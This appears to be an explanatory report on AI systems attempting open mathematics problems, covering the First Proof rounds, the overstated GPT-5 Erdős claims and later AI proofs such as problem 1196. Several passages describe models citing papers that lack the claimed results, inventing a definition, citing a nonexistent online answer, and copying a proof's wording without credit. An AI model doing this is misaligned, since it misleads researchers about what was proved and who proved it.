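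ProofCouncil also used an argument about pairs to prove the case p = 2/k for every k ≥ 6, which the referees thought was new. Larger groups of colors lead to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which concerns how many groups of a given size must have a nonnegative sum when the whole list of numbers does. Milojević and Sudakov had noticed this connection and used a partial result on the conjecture to prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed this connection, but all three referees still asked only for minor revisions. Its answer passed as a correct and partly original contribution, since neither the people nor the AI had a complete answer. The inequality may hold for every p up to 1/3, but Milojević and Sudakov suspect that proving this is about as hard as proving the whole conjecture.

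ChatGPT claimed a proof for the entire range up to 1/3, but the referees rejected it. The proof rests on two lemmas, one that reduces unequal weights to equal ones and one that deals with equal weights. For both, ChatGPT cited published work that does not contain them. The rest of the argument is correct, but the whole difficulty of the problem lies in what ChatGPT left unproved. A slightly weaker form of the first lemma is itself an open conjecture, which the referees thought was probably as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. UCLA's harness took a similar approach, and the referees found a counterexample to its comparison lemma.

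### What the referees complained about

Many of the other failures followed the same pattern. The systems wrote out routine steps in detail and hurried over the hard one, often by appealing to "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not support the claim. On problem 4, in geometry, ChatGPT attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The theorem was almost exactly what Guth had asked for, but it does not appear in the paper. On problem 10, Momus made up a definition and worked from it.

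Some errors were much harder to see. Problem 5 asks whether a certain equation with random noise has at most one long-run statistical equilibrium. ChatGPT skipped the central difficulty by citing a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere, and the organizers thought a non-expert would struggle to find the mistake. ProofCouncil solved the problem by a different route from the problem's contributors and proved a stronger intermediate result than theirs. All three referees called its proof essentially flawless. That proof is the round's best evidence that a system could do more than rework a known proof.

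Problem 2 is evidence of the opposite. It adapts a theorem about paper Möbius bands that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had proved in a recent paper. Three systems solved it by translating Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil copied his terminology and labels, in places line by line, without citing him. A human author who did this would be accused of plagiarism. Under the grading rule, the systems faced at most a request for minor revisions.

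Correct proofs were often unpleasant to read. None of the solutions to problems 2 and 7 had a figure, although geometers and topologists rely on figures. UCLA's harness used the word "admissible" throughout one proof without defining it, and elsewhere justified the obvious identity (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. One referee described a flawless ChatGPT proof as the human argument "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out."

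### The comparison with mathematicians

According to Castelvecchi's headline, humans had outperformed AI. In a sense they had scored ten out of ten, but only because the organizers accepted no problem without a human proof. Each contributor or small team had solved one problem of their own choosing, in their own specialty and in their own time. No one asked contributors such as Guth to spend 24 hours on the other nine. OpenAI guessed that a university department with the right expertise could conceivably solve many of the February questions in a week, but no one has tested that.

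The conditions also favored AI in some ways. It received precise questions that someone had already shown to have short answers, and several problems included the statement to prove. Without that help, problem 7's contributors spent two or three hours trying to prove something false before they looked for a counterexample.

Their notes do allow one useful comparison, between the time people needed and the number of systems that succeeded:

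| Problem | Human time | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | 2 weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5, equations with random noise | 4 to 5 weeks, three people | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | 4 to 5 months, two people | 2 of 3 |

The amount of human effort behind a problem was a poor guide to how difficult it would be for AI. ChatGPT solved problem 6 for $11, although the problem came out of months of work on a larger conjecture. ProofCouncil spent $951 on problem 4 and made only partial progress. Williams suggested to Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems were further from anything in the literature, in subject or in method. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team thought that the systems lacked one unexpected idea in some cases, and in others had the right approach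 but could not work out all the details.

### The October round

The round planned for the autumn reported on October 14, 2026. The organizers again used ten new problems, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) gives the limit on the human proofs as 12 pages. Thirty experts graded correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They could give negative marks, so a system did better to submit nothing than to submit a wrong proof. Scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which also gives the results for all five systems:

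| System | Main models | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | the model alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with five problems declined |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved each of the ten problems. In its announcement, First Proof (2026) puts the cost at $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for Astra, well below the June figures for ProofCouncil and ChatGPT. The rise from five to seven for OpenAI's model alone could be partly luck, because each round had only ten problems and they were different each time. ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine slightly overstates its improvement, because it lost one problem to technical errors in June. Still, there is no sign that the organizers had made the test easier, as the permitted length of the human proofs had more than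 doubled since February.

A harness did not always improve results. MerLean used Astra and solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone. Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. All its proofs had major errors, and the reviewers judged it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

The systems' writing improved less than their mathematics. The referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition, so a mathematician who wanted to use these results would often have to rewrite the solutions first.

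## What went wrong when GPT-5 was said to have solved ten Erdős problems?

In October 2025, four months before First Proof, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. But mathematicians had already published solutions to all ten, and GPT-5 had found them by searching the literature.

### How the claim grew

One evening that month, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing erdosproblems.com. As Howlett (2026) reports in *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, problem 339 seemed to him too approachable to still be open. He gave it to ChatGPT instead of searching Google for a solution, as he would have in the past, and ChatGPT named a paper that solved it.

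On October 12, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search." He wrote that it had "solved" (his quotation marks) problem 339 by realizing that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) reproduces the post.

Sawhney had meanwhile teamed up with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, to try other problems from the site. Sellke posted that GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more. This was also accurate, but only readers who knew how the site used the word "open" would have understood it correctly.

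Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and added that they had all been open for decades. Sellke had described a website's records, but Weil falsely claimed that the problems themselves had been unsolved. The phrase "found solutions" was also misleading, because a mathematician who finds a solution has usually worked it out. The Decoder points out that Bubeck used the same ambiguous phrase even though he knew what GPT-5 had contributed.

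Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the site, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation." GPT-5, he explained, had found references that he personally had not known about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologized, according to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

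Some of the criticism was also wrong. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own. But GPT-5 had named the papers, and it was OpenAI's staff who left the authors out of the announcement.

### What "open" means on Bloom's site

Bloom started his list in 2023 for his own use, because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Each open problem on Erdős Problems carries a disclaimer that its status reflects the site owner's current belief, with advice to search the literature before spending much effort on a solution.

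Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved, and some of those solutions were already years old. The site's users had been finding these older solutions by hand, and GPT-5 did the same work faster.

### What GPT-5 found

Sawhney and Sellke described their method that November in a chapter of Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. For every problem listed as open, they gave GPT-5 a link or screenshot and the same instructions to search the internet for a solution or partial progress. GPT-5 also filtered the responses before the two mathematicians checked them. They saw no invented references to solutions, though reports of partial progress were sometimes exaggerated.

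The ten problems were 223, 339, 494, 515, 621, 822, 903, 1043, 1079 and the second half of 883. The chapter also lists partial results on ten others (the October posts listed eleven) and a correction to a misprint in problem 1041. Bloom's site had 685 open problems at the end of that month, so GPT-5 had found full solutions to between 1 and 2 percent of those it searched. Nobody knows how many of the rest also had published solutions.

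Problem 339 concerns sets of numbers whose sums include every sufficiently large whole number. The squares are an example, since every positive whole number is the sum of at most four of them. Suppose every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of at most r members of a set. Must the numbers that are sums of exactly r different members make up a share of all whole numbers that does not shrink toward zero?

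Erdős and Ronald Graham had asked this in a work of about 100 pages that contains many other problems and has been cited roughly 700 times. One of the papers citing it, *A proof of two Erdos' conjectures on restricted addition and further results* (Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne, 2003), proves that the answer is yes. The answer is almost clear from the title, but only to someone who knows that "restricted addition" means adding different members of a set. GPT-5 Pro found the paper on the first attempt, after users of Bloom's site had discussed the problem without finding it.

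The solution to problem 515 was harder to recognize. The problem is about entire functions, which are smooth everywhere on the complex plane. Erdős asked whether every entire function f that is not a polynomial has a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ. For f(z) = e^z, the positive real axis works because e^(−λx) shrinks exponentially. A 1984 paper settles the general case without mentioning Erdős or his question. It is about integrals of e^(−F), where F is a subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the center of a circle never exceeds its average around the circle. Setting F = λ log|f|, which is subharmonic, turns e^(−F) into |f|^(−λ), the function in Erdős's question.

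The logarithm of |f| is minus infinity wherever f is zero, so the theorem applies only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows that value. GPT-5 helped Sawhney and Sellke find the passages that made the definition clear.

Christian Pommerenke solved Problem 1043 in 1961, but his solution was easy to miss. The problem concerns the region where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. For f(z) = z, the region is a disk whose shadow on any line has length 2. Erdős and two coauthors asked whether every such region has a shadow of length 2 or less in some direction. Pommerenke showed that the answer is no, because one region's shadows are all longer than 2.386. His solution was a brief remark between two theorems, and the paper's review in MathSciNet, the standard database, didn't mention it. Most of the argument was in an earlier paper of his in German,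 which GPT-5 translated and explained.

In at least one case GPT-5 also added a step of its own, which was easy but which an ordinary search engine could not have supplied. Problem 750 concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The problem is, roughly, to find a graph that needs infinitely many colors if joined points must have different colors, but in which every group of m points contains nearly m/2 points with no lines between them. A 1982 paper constructs graphs in which nearly all the points in any group of m can be split into two sets, with no lines inside either set. GPT-5 observed that the larger set must contain nearly m/2 points, which partly answers Erdős's question.

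Bubeck and colleagues credit GPT-5 with a genuine understanding of mathematics. Several of them, including Bubeck, Sellke and Weil, work for OpenAI, so they have a stake in that conclusion. Still, anyone can check the references, and matching a question about entire functions to a theorem about subharmonic functions takes more than a keyword search.

### Why solutions get lost

Erdős wrote more than 1,500 papers and scattered his questions through them, and the solutions are scattered too. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on what is now problem 490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful problem. He eventually discovered, without GPT-5, that a 1976 paper had solved it. Its title, "On a problem of P. Erdős," would fit hundreds of papers. Searching for "problem 490" would not have helped either, because the numbers come from Bloom's website and older papers do not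 use them.

Some authors solved an Erdős problem without knowing it. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in an offhand remark, and its authors seem to have been unaware of the question. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that most Erdős problems are isolated questions whose solutions have no wider consequences. Other mathematicians rarely cite such solutions, so they are hard to find by following references.

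Finding an existing solution can save someone months of work on a settled question, and it corrects the record of which problems remain open. Bloom told OpenAI that GPT-5's literature searching was "already useful and impressive enough" without being exaggerated. By February 2026, AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly by finding existing solutions.

### When a model repeats a proof without its source

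GPT-5 could cite papers in October because it was searching for them. A model can also reproduce a published proof from its training text, in new words and without a citation. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it predicts text better, but it keeps no record of which document had which effect. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), which reports on Aletheia's run on the open Erdős problems in December 2025, calls this "subconscious plagiarism."

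Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, seem to have run into this problem. They asked GPT-5 how many constraints a certain kind of error-correcting code needs. It gave several false arguments, including one that cited a nonexistent online answer, before giving an elegant, correct proof of a lower bound. Guruswami and Gopalan found a construction that showed the bound was exact, and were excited to have settled a question they had wondered about for years. They soon learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result almost three years earlier, with the same proof of the lower bound. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro what it knew about the question, it found Alon's paper.

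Problem 397 is a case where nobody can tell whether the model remembered the solution. It concerns the central binomial coefficients. The k-th of these, C(k), is the number of ways to choose k objects from 2k, so C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. Erdős and Graham asked whether there are only finitely many ways for a product of some of these numbers to equal a product of different ones. In January 2026, Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to find an infinite family. Its first member is

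C(2) × C(6) × C(49) = C(3) × C(4) × C(50).

This is easy to check without computing the two enormous numbers. Dividing C(x) by the coefficient before it gives 4 − 2/x, so C(50) is 3.96 times C(49). The remaining factors multiply to 5,544 (6 × 924) on the left and 1,400 (20 × 70) on the right. The two sides are equal because 1,400 × 3.96 = 5,544.

The same trick works for every k from 3 up. C(k − 1) × C(2k) is 4 − 1/(2k − 1)² times C(k) × C(2k − 2). If x = 2(2k − 1)², this factor equals 4 − 2/x, which is also the ratio of C(x) to C(x − 1). So C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(x − 1) equals C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(x). For k = 3, x is 50.

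Aristotle, a program from the startup Harmonic, translated the proof into Lean, and the mathematician Terence Tao accepted it, according to eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem*. Then somebody noticed that the problem was essentially the same as a question on China's 2012 IMO team selection test. A contest forum user had called that question "too easy." The problem had stayed open on Bloom's site because nobody had connected it with the test question.

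Aletheia had produced the same family of solutions a month before Somani. Feng and colleagues searched its reasoning log and found no sign that it had looked up the contest solution, but they could not rule out that the solution, or something based on it, was in the training data. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397* records other families from a commenter on Bloom's site and a different construction by Noam Elkies. Since other solutions exist, models from two companies may have given the same formula because both learned it from a common source. But the identity is simple enough that they could also have found it independently.

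Dates can sometimes show whether a model copied a solution. Aletheia solved part of problem 935 with the same construction as a comment that Wouter van Doorn had posted on Bloom's site on November 20, 2025. Aletheia had not copied the comment, which was too recent to be in its training data and was on a page that, according to the log, it had not opened. The underlying argument is nevertheless well known to specialists. Problem 397 cannot be tested this way because its solution had been public for more than a decade.

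Lean cannot help with any of this, because a copied proof is as correct as the original.

### Checks on novelty

Another mistaken claim followed on Christmas morning 2025, when Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time an AI had solved an Erdős problem on its own before any person had. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was his second of the kind, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

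By then Bloom, Tao and others had begun to note on a problem's page when GPT-5 and other models had looked for a solution and found none. Sawhney and Sellke call such a note a "soft certificate" that the answer is probably not in print. Tao also started a public wiki that tracks AI contributions, and its editors reclassify a result when an earlier solution turns up. Bloom's site now takes each problem's status from the wiki, so the site's accuracy no longer depends on one person's reading. Even so, Bloom commented in a discussion among Lean users (Huschenbeth, 2026, *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*) that whether a problem counts as solved is often a matter of taste. For instance, a proof may cover all large numbers but leave a finite calculation that nobody has done.

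People who announce solutions now tend to say more about earlier work. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), which presents Barreto and Price's next solution, compares the proof with older results on closely related questions. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public log of AI attempts on open problems, has a separate label for attempts that only reproduce a known result.

Such checks made a large difference at DeepMind, whose team at one point believed that Aletheia had produced nine new solutions in its December run. By publication, the count had fallen to four as the team searched the literature and consulted outside experts. Feng and colleagues found it harder to judge whether a solution was new than whether its proof was correct, and they describe their classification as at best an upper limit on novelty.

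A literature search cannot prove that a solution is new, because it may miss an old paper that already contains the result. In January 2026, Somani obtained an AI proof for problem 281. Another user of Bloom's site soon showed that the result follows from a 1936 theorem of Davenport and Erdős combined with a theorem of Rogers. An AI search would probably have missed Rogers's theorem, which is apparently not available online and is cited in few papers. The AI proof took a different route, so it may still have contained something new.

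Finding the earlier papers does not always settle what is new. *FrontierMath Erdos*, which Bloom co-wrote, notes that experts can need time to tell a significant idea from a repackaging of existing work. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people had already found every AI solution with no known precedent, but considered the results too minor to publish.

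## Which minor Erdős problems did AI solve, and how new were the proofs?

Between January and April 2026, AI solved several Erdős problems that have no known earlier solution. Problem 728 was the first that mathematicians credited to AI alone, but its proof closely resembled published work. Specialists had tried and failed to solve Problem 1196, and the AI proof introduced a method that was soon used to settle other conjectures.

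### Problem 728

The factorial of n, written n!, is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Erdős proved that if a! × b! divides n!, then a + b can exceed n by at most a constant times the logarithm of n, which grows very slowly. Problem 728 is to determine how large the excess, k = a + b − n, can be under the looser condition that a! × b! divides n! × k!. For example, a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6 give k = 2, and 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440.

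The wording on Bloom's site was vague, and without further conditions the question is trivial. If a = n, then k = b and the two products are identical, so k can be arbitrarily large. A sensible version must keep a and b well below n, for instance under 90 percent of it. On January 4, 2026, Barreto announced a Lean proof of one reading of the problem. Users of the site discussed what Erdős had meant and decided that the proof was only a partial result. Lean could not have detected the mismatch because it does not check whether a formal statement means what Erdős intended.

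The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the users had settled on. The model did so in ordinary mathematical prose, and Harmonic's Aristotle turned the result into a Lean proof by January 6. Tao vouched that the AI had worked autonomously. Some users thought the second proof had relied on a person's observation, which *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* describes as a misunderstanding. People had still chosen the problem and repaired the question. Barreto and Price had also learned to present problems as easier than they were, because the model made little headway when they told it the answer was unknown, Quanta Magazine reports.

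The theorem is that k can be roughly any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. The condition is then that the number of ways to choose k objects from m + k must divide the number of ways to choose m from 2m.

One number divides another if no prime appears more often in the first number's factorization than in the second's. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides the larger coefficient equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For m = 4 and k = 2, the two coefficients are 15 and 70, and 15 does not divide 70 because 70 has no factor of 3. This matches Kummer's theorem, since 4 is written 11 in base 3, and 11 + 11 = 22 has no carries. For m = 3 and the same k, the coefficients are 10 and 20, and 10 divides 20.

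The proof therefore requires an m that produces many carries in every small base and for which none of the next k numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. Only primes up to 2k need checking. In those bases, the digits of a typical m look random, so about a third to a half of them are large enough to force a carry, and very high prime powers are rare. The proof counts the values of m between some large M and 2M that fail either condition. There are fewer of these than numbers in the range, so at least one m meets both.

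A user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none for problem 728. But the method was familiar, since Carl Pomerance had used carries and random-looking digits in 2015 to prove that, for any fixed k, m + k divides the larger coefficient for almost every m. When users of the site told Pomerance about the AI proof, he replied that modifying his own argument should give a similar result, and he soon wrote it up. AI had also solved problems 729 and 401 by January 11, and small changes to the 728 argument settle both.

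Tao was less interested in the solution than in how quickly AI could write and revise different versions of the text, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Aristotle's Lean code was hard for people to read. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, worked with ChatGPT to turn it back into ordinary mathematics, then checked and rewrote the result.

### Problem 281

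In an infinite list of different spacings, such as 2, 4, 7 and so on, each spacing removes evenly spaced whole numbers from a chosen starting point. A spacing of 4 might remove 1, 5, 9 and so on. Erdős and Graham considered lists for which the surviving numbers make up a zero share of all whole numbers, whatever the starting points. They asked whether some finite part of such a list must already remove 99 percent of the numbers, or any other share short of 100 percent, whatever the starting points. The difficulty is that different starting points might require longer and longer parts of the list.

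The proof that Somani obtained from GPT-5.2 Pro used ergodic theory, which studies long-run averages in systems that change over time. Suppose no finite part of the list is enough. Then one can choose starting points that leave at least 1 percent of the numbers after every finite number of steps. The share left after infinitely many steps could still be zero. But if all the starting points are shifted by random amounts that are consistent with one another, then by an ergodic theorem at least 1 percent of the numbers almost always remain even after infinitely many steps. The shifted starting points are also a permissible choice, so this contradicts the problem's assumption about the list.

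Tao was more impressed by the absence of errors than by the method. The argument depends on taking limits in the right order, and he thought earlier models would almost certainly have got the order wrong. He called the result "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

The AI proof's novelty became less clear when KoishiChan found a short derivation of the result from older theorems. Rogers's theorem implies that the most numbers remain when every pattern starts at zero. With spacings of 2 and 4, for instance, starting both patterns at zero leaves half of all numbers, while starting the second at 1 leaves only a quarter. It is therefore enough to check the case where every pattern starts at zero, which Davenport and Erdős had proved in 1936. Erdős seems not to have known Rogers's theorem when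 he posed the problem. Tao judged the AI proof "rather different" from that derivation, so it was probably new, even though the result followed easily from older theorems.

### Problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. The primes are one example, and {2, 5, 9, 21} is another. Erdős measured such sets by adding 1/(n log n) over their members, where log is the natural logarithm. He proved in 1935 that this sum stays below the same fixed bound for every primitive set. The primes give about 1.637, and in 2022 Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford, proved that no primitive set gives more.

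Problem 1196 is about primitive sets that contain only large numbers. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least x, the largest possible sum approaches 1 as x grows. Lichtman had shown that the sum is at most about 1.399 for large enough x, but could not lower that bound to 1.

On April 13, 2026, Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. He was 23 and had dropped out of college, and he told Scientific American that he hadn't known what the problem was (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*). The model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up as a paper, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Lean has since verified a version of the proof.

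The idea is to build a random chain of numbers in which each divides the next, such as 1, 3, 12, 60. A primitive set can contain at most one member of any such chain, so the random chain's probabilities of passing through each member of the set add up to at most 1. The remaining task is to design the chain so that it passes through each large n with probability very close to 1/(n log n). Erdős's sum is then also at most about 1, which is the conjecture.

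It is easiest to describe the chain in reverse, as a way of breaking a number down to 1. Earlier work on primitive sets had in effect always removed the largest prime factor, so 12 became 4. The new proof chooses what to remove at random, using the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in the study of primes. This function assigns log p to every power of a prime p and zero to every other number. Its values at the divisors of n add up to log n, so dividing each value by log n gives a set of probabilities:

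| Step from 12 | Old process | New process |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by 3, leaving 4 | 100% | 44% |
| Divide by 2, leaving 6 | 0% | 28% |
| Divide by 4, leaving 3 | 0% | 28% |

In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), on the blog What's new, Tao explains that the old chain always removes the largest prime, which steers it toward numbers whose largest prime is unusually small. It can therefore pass through some numbers too rarely, by a factor of up to about 1.78, and the simplest argument using it proves only that the sum is at most 1.78. Lichtman had reached a bound of 1.399 by also tracking the second-largest prime. The new process doesn't have this bias, so the extra factor disappears.

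### Was it luck?

Tao at first thought the model had been somewhat lucky. In the discussion on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, he and others tried similar random processes and found that the obvious formulas picked up awkward extra factors when a prime was repeated. OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning did not show where the idea came from. The model started with random chains, dropped them, looked for counterexamples and then went back to chains, but the von Mangoldt function did not appear in the summary.

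Tao also worried about survivor bias. People were running thousands of attempts on Erdős problems and reporting almost only the successes, so one striking proof might be the result of trying many things at random. He suggested running the model on 1196 again, without internet access. Arb Research, a consultancy, ran GPT-5.4 Pro ten more times and asked it not to search the web. In eight runs, the model claimed a proof after between 38 and 67 minutes. It built a random chain in almost all of them, but never made the von Mangoldt process as prominent as it was in Price's proof.

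This is good evidence that the first success was not a fluke, but it also suggests that the problem was easier than its history implied. Tao concluded from a quick reading of the runs that several natural approaches work, and that the earlier literature had focused on a less effective one.

### Tao's register and the trade-off

The wiki where Tao tracks AI contributions separates several kinds of result: proofs by AI alone, AI proofs that build on earlier work or turn out to have a published counterpart, joint work by people and AI, and literature searches. A single total for "Erdős problems solved by AI" can be misleading because it mixes these. Six announcements made between Christmas 2025 and the end of January 2026, for problems 281, 333, 397, 401, 728 and 729, show how quickly the number falls:

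| What is counted | Total |
|---|---|
| Problems announced as solved by AI | 6 |
| Leaving out 333 and 397, whose solutions were already public | 4 |
| Also leaving out 281, which follows quickly from old theorems | 3 |
| Separate arguments needed for the remaining three | 1 |

Larger totals, including the count of about 100 problems that AI had helped to reclassify by February, also fall when older solutions are excluded. Google DeepMind's January paper covered 13 problems, but for nine of them the AI had found or reproduced an older solution.

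Even within one category, counting problems gives easy and hard ones the same weight. Tao has warned that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by orders of magnitude and that many had never been studied seriously. In January he estimated that only 1 to 2 percent of open problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal human help.

In the middle of that month, Tao described a trade-off between how much AI did and how difficult or novel the result was. When AI worked alone, the proofs were short and mostly followed a standard technique, and people often found a very similar result in the literature. AI could also improve an existing solution, for example by extending a partial result to a full one. People and AI together produced moderately complicated and new solutions, with AI supplying key calculations or steps. For the hardest problems, people did most of the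 mathematics and used AI for secondary jobs such as code, references and pictures.

Problems 728 and 1141 both fit this description well. Problem 1141, one of several that an internal OpenAI model solved that spring, concerns numbers n for which n − k² is prime whenever k² is less than n and k shares no factor with n. The number 20 qualifies because 20 − 1 = 19 and 20 − 9 = 11 are both prime. There are only finitely many such numbers, and Alexeev, Putterman and colleagues (2026) describe a closely related proof in the same paper as a short deduction from an existing theorem about small primes. They also gave each problem in the paper to the public GPT-5.4 Pro five times, and it succeeded only in isolated attempts, so a model could not necessarily find even a short proof reliably.

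Tao's trade-off accurately described the results available in January, but by April there was at least one clear exception, Problem 1196. The model worked alone on a question that specialists had tried to answer, and it did not use their standard technique.

### Leftovers or real mathematics?

Most of the problems solved in January were arguably easy ones that had been overlooked. Pomerance saw how to adapt his own work to problem 728 within days of hearing about it, which suggests that the problem had stayed open because few people with the right background had looked at it. When Bloom built the site, he hoped that modern techniques might solve many of the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones that would show the limits of mathematical knowledge.

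But a problem can look easy simply because someone has found a short proof. Mathematicians value such proofs when they reveal a connection that others had missed, and by that standard the proof of 1196 was a real contribution. Lichtman compared it to cutting a Gordian knot. The problem had not been neglected. He had long wanted to extend his method from the two largest prime factors to the largest three, four and beyond, but each extra prime made the calculation more complicated. He had occasionally asked researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind whether AI could help, with mixed results.

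Tao told Scientific American that the people who had worked on 1196 "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one." In hindsight, it was a little like an olympiad problem, with a fairly short solution that used known tools. The von Mangoldt function dates from the 19th century, and combinatorialists had been using random chains in a similar way since the 1960s. Unlike olympiad contestants, though, the people working on 1196 didn't know in advance that such a solution existed.

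The method has also been useful elsewhere, which is unusual for the solution of a minor Erdős problem. *Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) uses it to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem and to settle three more open questions. One is problem 1217, also from 1966, about how long a chain of divisors a sufficiently dense set must contain. GPT-5.4 Pro again found the first proof on its own. For the shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem, people chose the random process and suggested two of the key lemmas. Przemek Chojecki used similar ideas to solve problem 858, but wrote on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #858* that it took a messy exchange with several copies of GPT-5.4 Pro rather than one prompt.

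People did much of the work of making the method usable. Lichtman called the model's original write-up "quite poor" and said that it took an expert to work out what it meant. He, Tao and their coauthors shortened the proof, identified the random process as its central idea and connected it with the earlier literature, including work by Lichtman that turned out to use a simpler chain of the same kind. Tao thinks the method offers a new way to study how large numbers are built from primes, but said in April that its long-term significance was not yet clear.

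## How often does AI succeed on open problems when failures are counted?

Much of the public evidence on AI and open problems is affected by survivor bias, which had made Tao wary of the proof of problem 1196. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay that grew out of his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) warns that most of the evidence was not "gathered under controlled scientific conditions." Announcements often omit the failures, the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human guidance, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) add that different models rarely attempt the same problems, so it is hard to tell which is best or when AI first became able to solve a given problem.

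To calculate AI's success rate, we need to know how many problems it attempted, since ten solutions would be an excellent result from 20 attempts but a poor one from 4,000. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, a survey from August 2026, lists at least 50 open problems that AI helped to settle. It includes only fully resolved problems, so readers can't tell from the list how often AI fails.

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven kept an early database of AI attempts on Erdős problems that recorded failures as well as successes. In January 2026, The Decoder reported that only 1 to 2 percent of these attempts had succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. Several larger studies have since fixed the list of problems in advance and counted every failure.

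### Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems

In Aletheia's December 2025 run on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open, its verifier approved 212 solutions, and mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of those:

| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

Most of the 50 irrelevant solutions came from ambiguous terms. Aletheia did not have the definitions that Bloom's site uses, and it often chose another valid meaning. In other cases, the site or Erdős himself had written the problem down incorrectly. Aletheia found a correct and nontrivial solution to problem 75 as Erdős had stated it in one of his papers, but outside experts recognized that the statement was a mistake.

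Only four of the last 13 seemed new, and two of those solved just one part of a problem with several parts. The run's success rate therefore depends on which solutions count and what they are divided by. The 13 solutions are 6.5 percent of the 200 graded and 1.9 percent of all 700 problems. The four that seemed new are 0.6 percent of the 700, and the two that were also complete are 0.3 percent. Feng and colleagues thought that none of the four deserved its own research paper.

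The run may have contained a few more correct solutions. The team did not have enough experts to read the responses the verifier had rejected, and non-specialists did the first round of grading quickly. The graders also sometimes disagreed. Four of five mathematicians accepted Aletheia's original proof for problem 1051, but the fifth objected that it passed over an important step by appealing to "standard comparison theorems." They never agreed, and the team published a proof from another run instead.

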